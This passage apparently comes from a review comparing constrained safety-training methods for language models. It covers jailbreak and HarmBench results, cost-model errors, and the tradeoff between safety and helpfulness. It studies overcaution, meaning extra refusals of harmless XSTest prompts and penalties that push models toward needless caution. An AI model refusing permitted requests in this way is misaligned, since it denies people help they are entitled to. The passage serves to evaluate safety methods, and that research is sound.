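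Some experiments test unfamiliar or hostile prompts. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request as something innocent, CS-RLHF gave 14 unsafe responses and Safe RLHF gave 98. However, these counts come from the CS-RLHF cost model, which Pandit and colleagues had trained on jailbreaks from their own collection. RAD was tested on HarmBench, a separate set of adversarial prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Its CVaR version was less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, a difference well within the spread between runs. The gap was larger for the version with exponentially rising weights, which was less harmful in 28.0% and more harmful in 19.9%.

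Errors in the scores or labels affect all of these methods, and penalizing responses individually makes some of those errors matter more. Suppose a harmless response has a true cost of −1 and the cost model's errors have a standard deviation of 3. These errors cancel in a plain average, but RePO counts only the errors that push the score above zero, so the response receives an average penalty of about 0.76 if the errors are normally distributed. The language model can lower that penalty by answering more cautiously than necessary.

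HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF. Whether a model passes HC-RLHF's test therefore depends partly on an arbitrary zero. RAD's cost model also lacks these labels, but its constraint compares two models, so the position of the zero doesn't affect the constraint, only the reported shares of "safe" responses.

Replacing the cost model can matter as much as changing the constraint. Pandit and colleagues had human experts check 1,000 Safe RLHF responses. Safe RLHF's cost model classified only 94 of them as safe, whereas the new classifier classified 786 as safe. The experts agreed with 714 of those but judged the other 72 unsafe, which is the dangerous kind of error. The cost model did far worse here than the accuracy of about 86% that Dai and colleagues had measured for it, so the choice of prompts probably explains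 part of the result.

### The price in refusals and helpfulness

SafeDPO provides the clearest measurement of how stricter safety can increase refusals of harmless prompts. Kim and colleagues used XSTest, which contains 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound harmful, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, Safe RLHF answered 15.5% of the harmful prompts unsafely and at least partly refused 3.2% of the harmless ones. SafeDPO gave no unsafe answers but refused 12.4% of the harmless prompts.

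SafeDPO avoided 31 unsafe answers but produced 23 extra refusals. This tradeoff looks worse when harmful requests are rare. If they made up 1% of prompts and the rest resembled XSTest's, there would be about 59 extra refusals for each unsafe answer avoided. The actual ratio should be lower, because ordinary prompts sound less alarming than XSTest's.

The difference is smaller in human ratings. Five annotators scored SafeDPO 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, and Safe RLHF 0.932 and 0.497. The model before safety training scored 0.43 for safety and 0.868 for helpfulness. Much of the loss in helpfulness is intended, because the test questions included many that a safe model shouldn't answer fully. In the LARA experiments, Chittepu and colleagues found that Safe RLHF balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than SafeDPO, so the ranking depends on the models and the training set-up.

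Papers on the other methods report little or no loss of reward or helpfulness. RePO raised the average reward of both language models above their starting levels. On XSTest, human judges found that CS-RLHF responded properly to 225 of the 250 harmless prompts and 191 of the 200 harmful ones, compared with 221 and 179 for Safe RLHF. RAD's responses were less helpful than Safe RLHF's with CVaR weights, and about as helpful with equal or exponential weights.

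GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF more helpful than Safe RLHF in 55 of 100 comparisons and less helpful in 30. A stricter limit can't raise the best achievable reward, so this gain must come from differences in training or from GPT-4's judging. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 favours safer responses even when asked only about helpfulness. In their study, GPT-4 rated SafeDPO the most helpful model, while the human annotators clearly preferred the model without safety training.

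### Fixed penalties and the case for multipliers

RePO and CS-RLHF both abandon the ordinary Lagrange multiplier, and both report safer models than Safe RLHF. Unlike a fixed weighted sum of reward and cost, both keep the limit in the training objective and penalize only costs above it. In theory, any sufficiently large weight then works, which removes one of the main practical reasons for using a multiplier, namely to find the single right weight without a search. In practice, Pandit and colleagues still searched for λ, and RePO still needs a ceiling.

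Pandit and colleagues also object that multiplier methods guarantee safety only for an average of many policies, which is useless for a large network. This is a fair criticism of many convergence proofs, but it doesn't apply to the constrained problem in Safe RLHF, where the KL penalty ensures that each multiplier value has only one optimal policy.

The main comparisons don't isolate the effect of a fixed penalty. CS-RLHF changed the cost model along with the penalty, and RePO changed the cost signal along with the rule for λ. HC-RLHF and most versions of RAD kept a multiplier and still produced a larger share of safe responses than Safe RLHF, at least by their own cost models. The choice of what to limit may therefore matter more than whether the weight is fixed or learned. Testing this would require training with the same cost model under both kinds of limit, each with a fixed and a learned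 weight.
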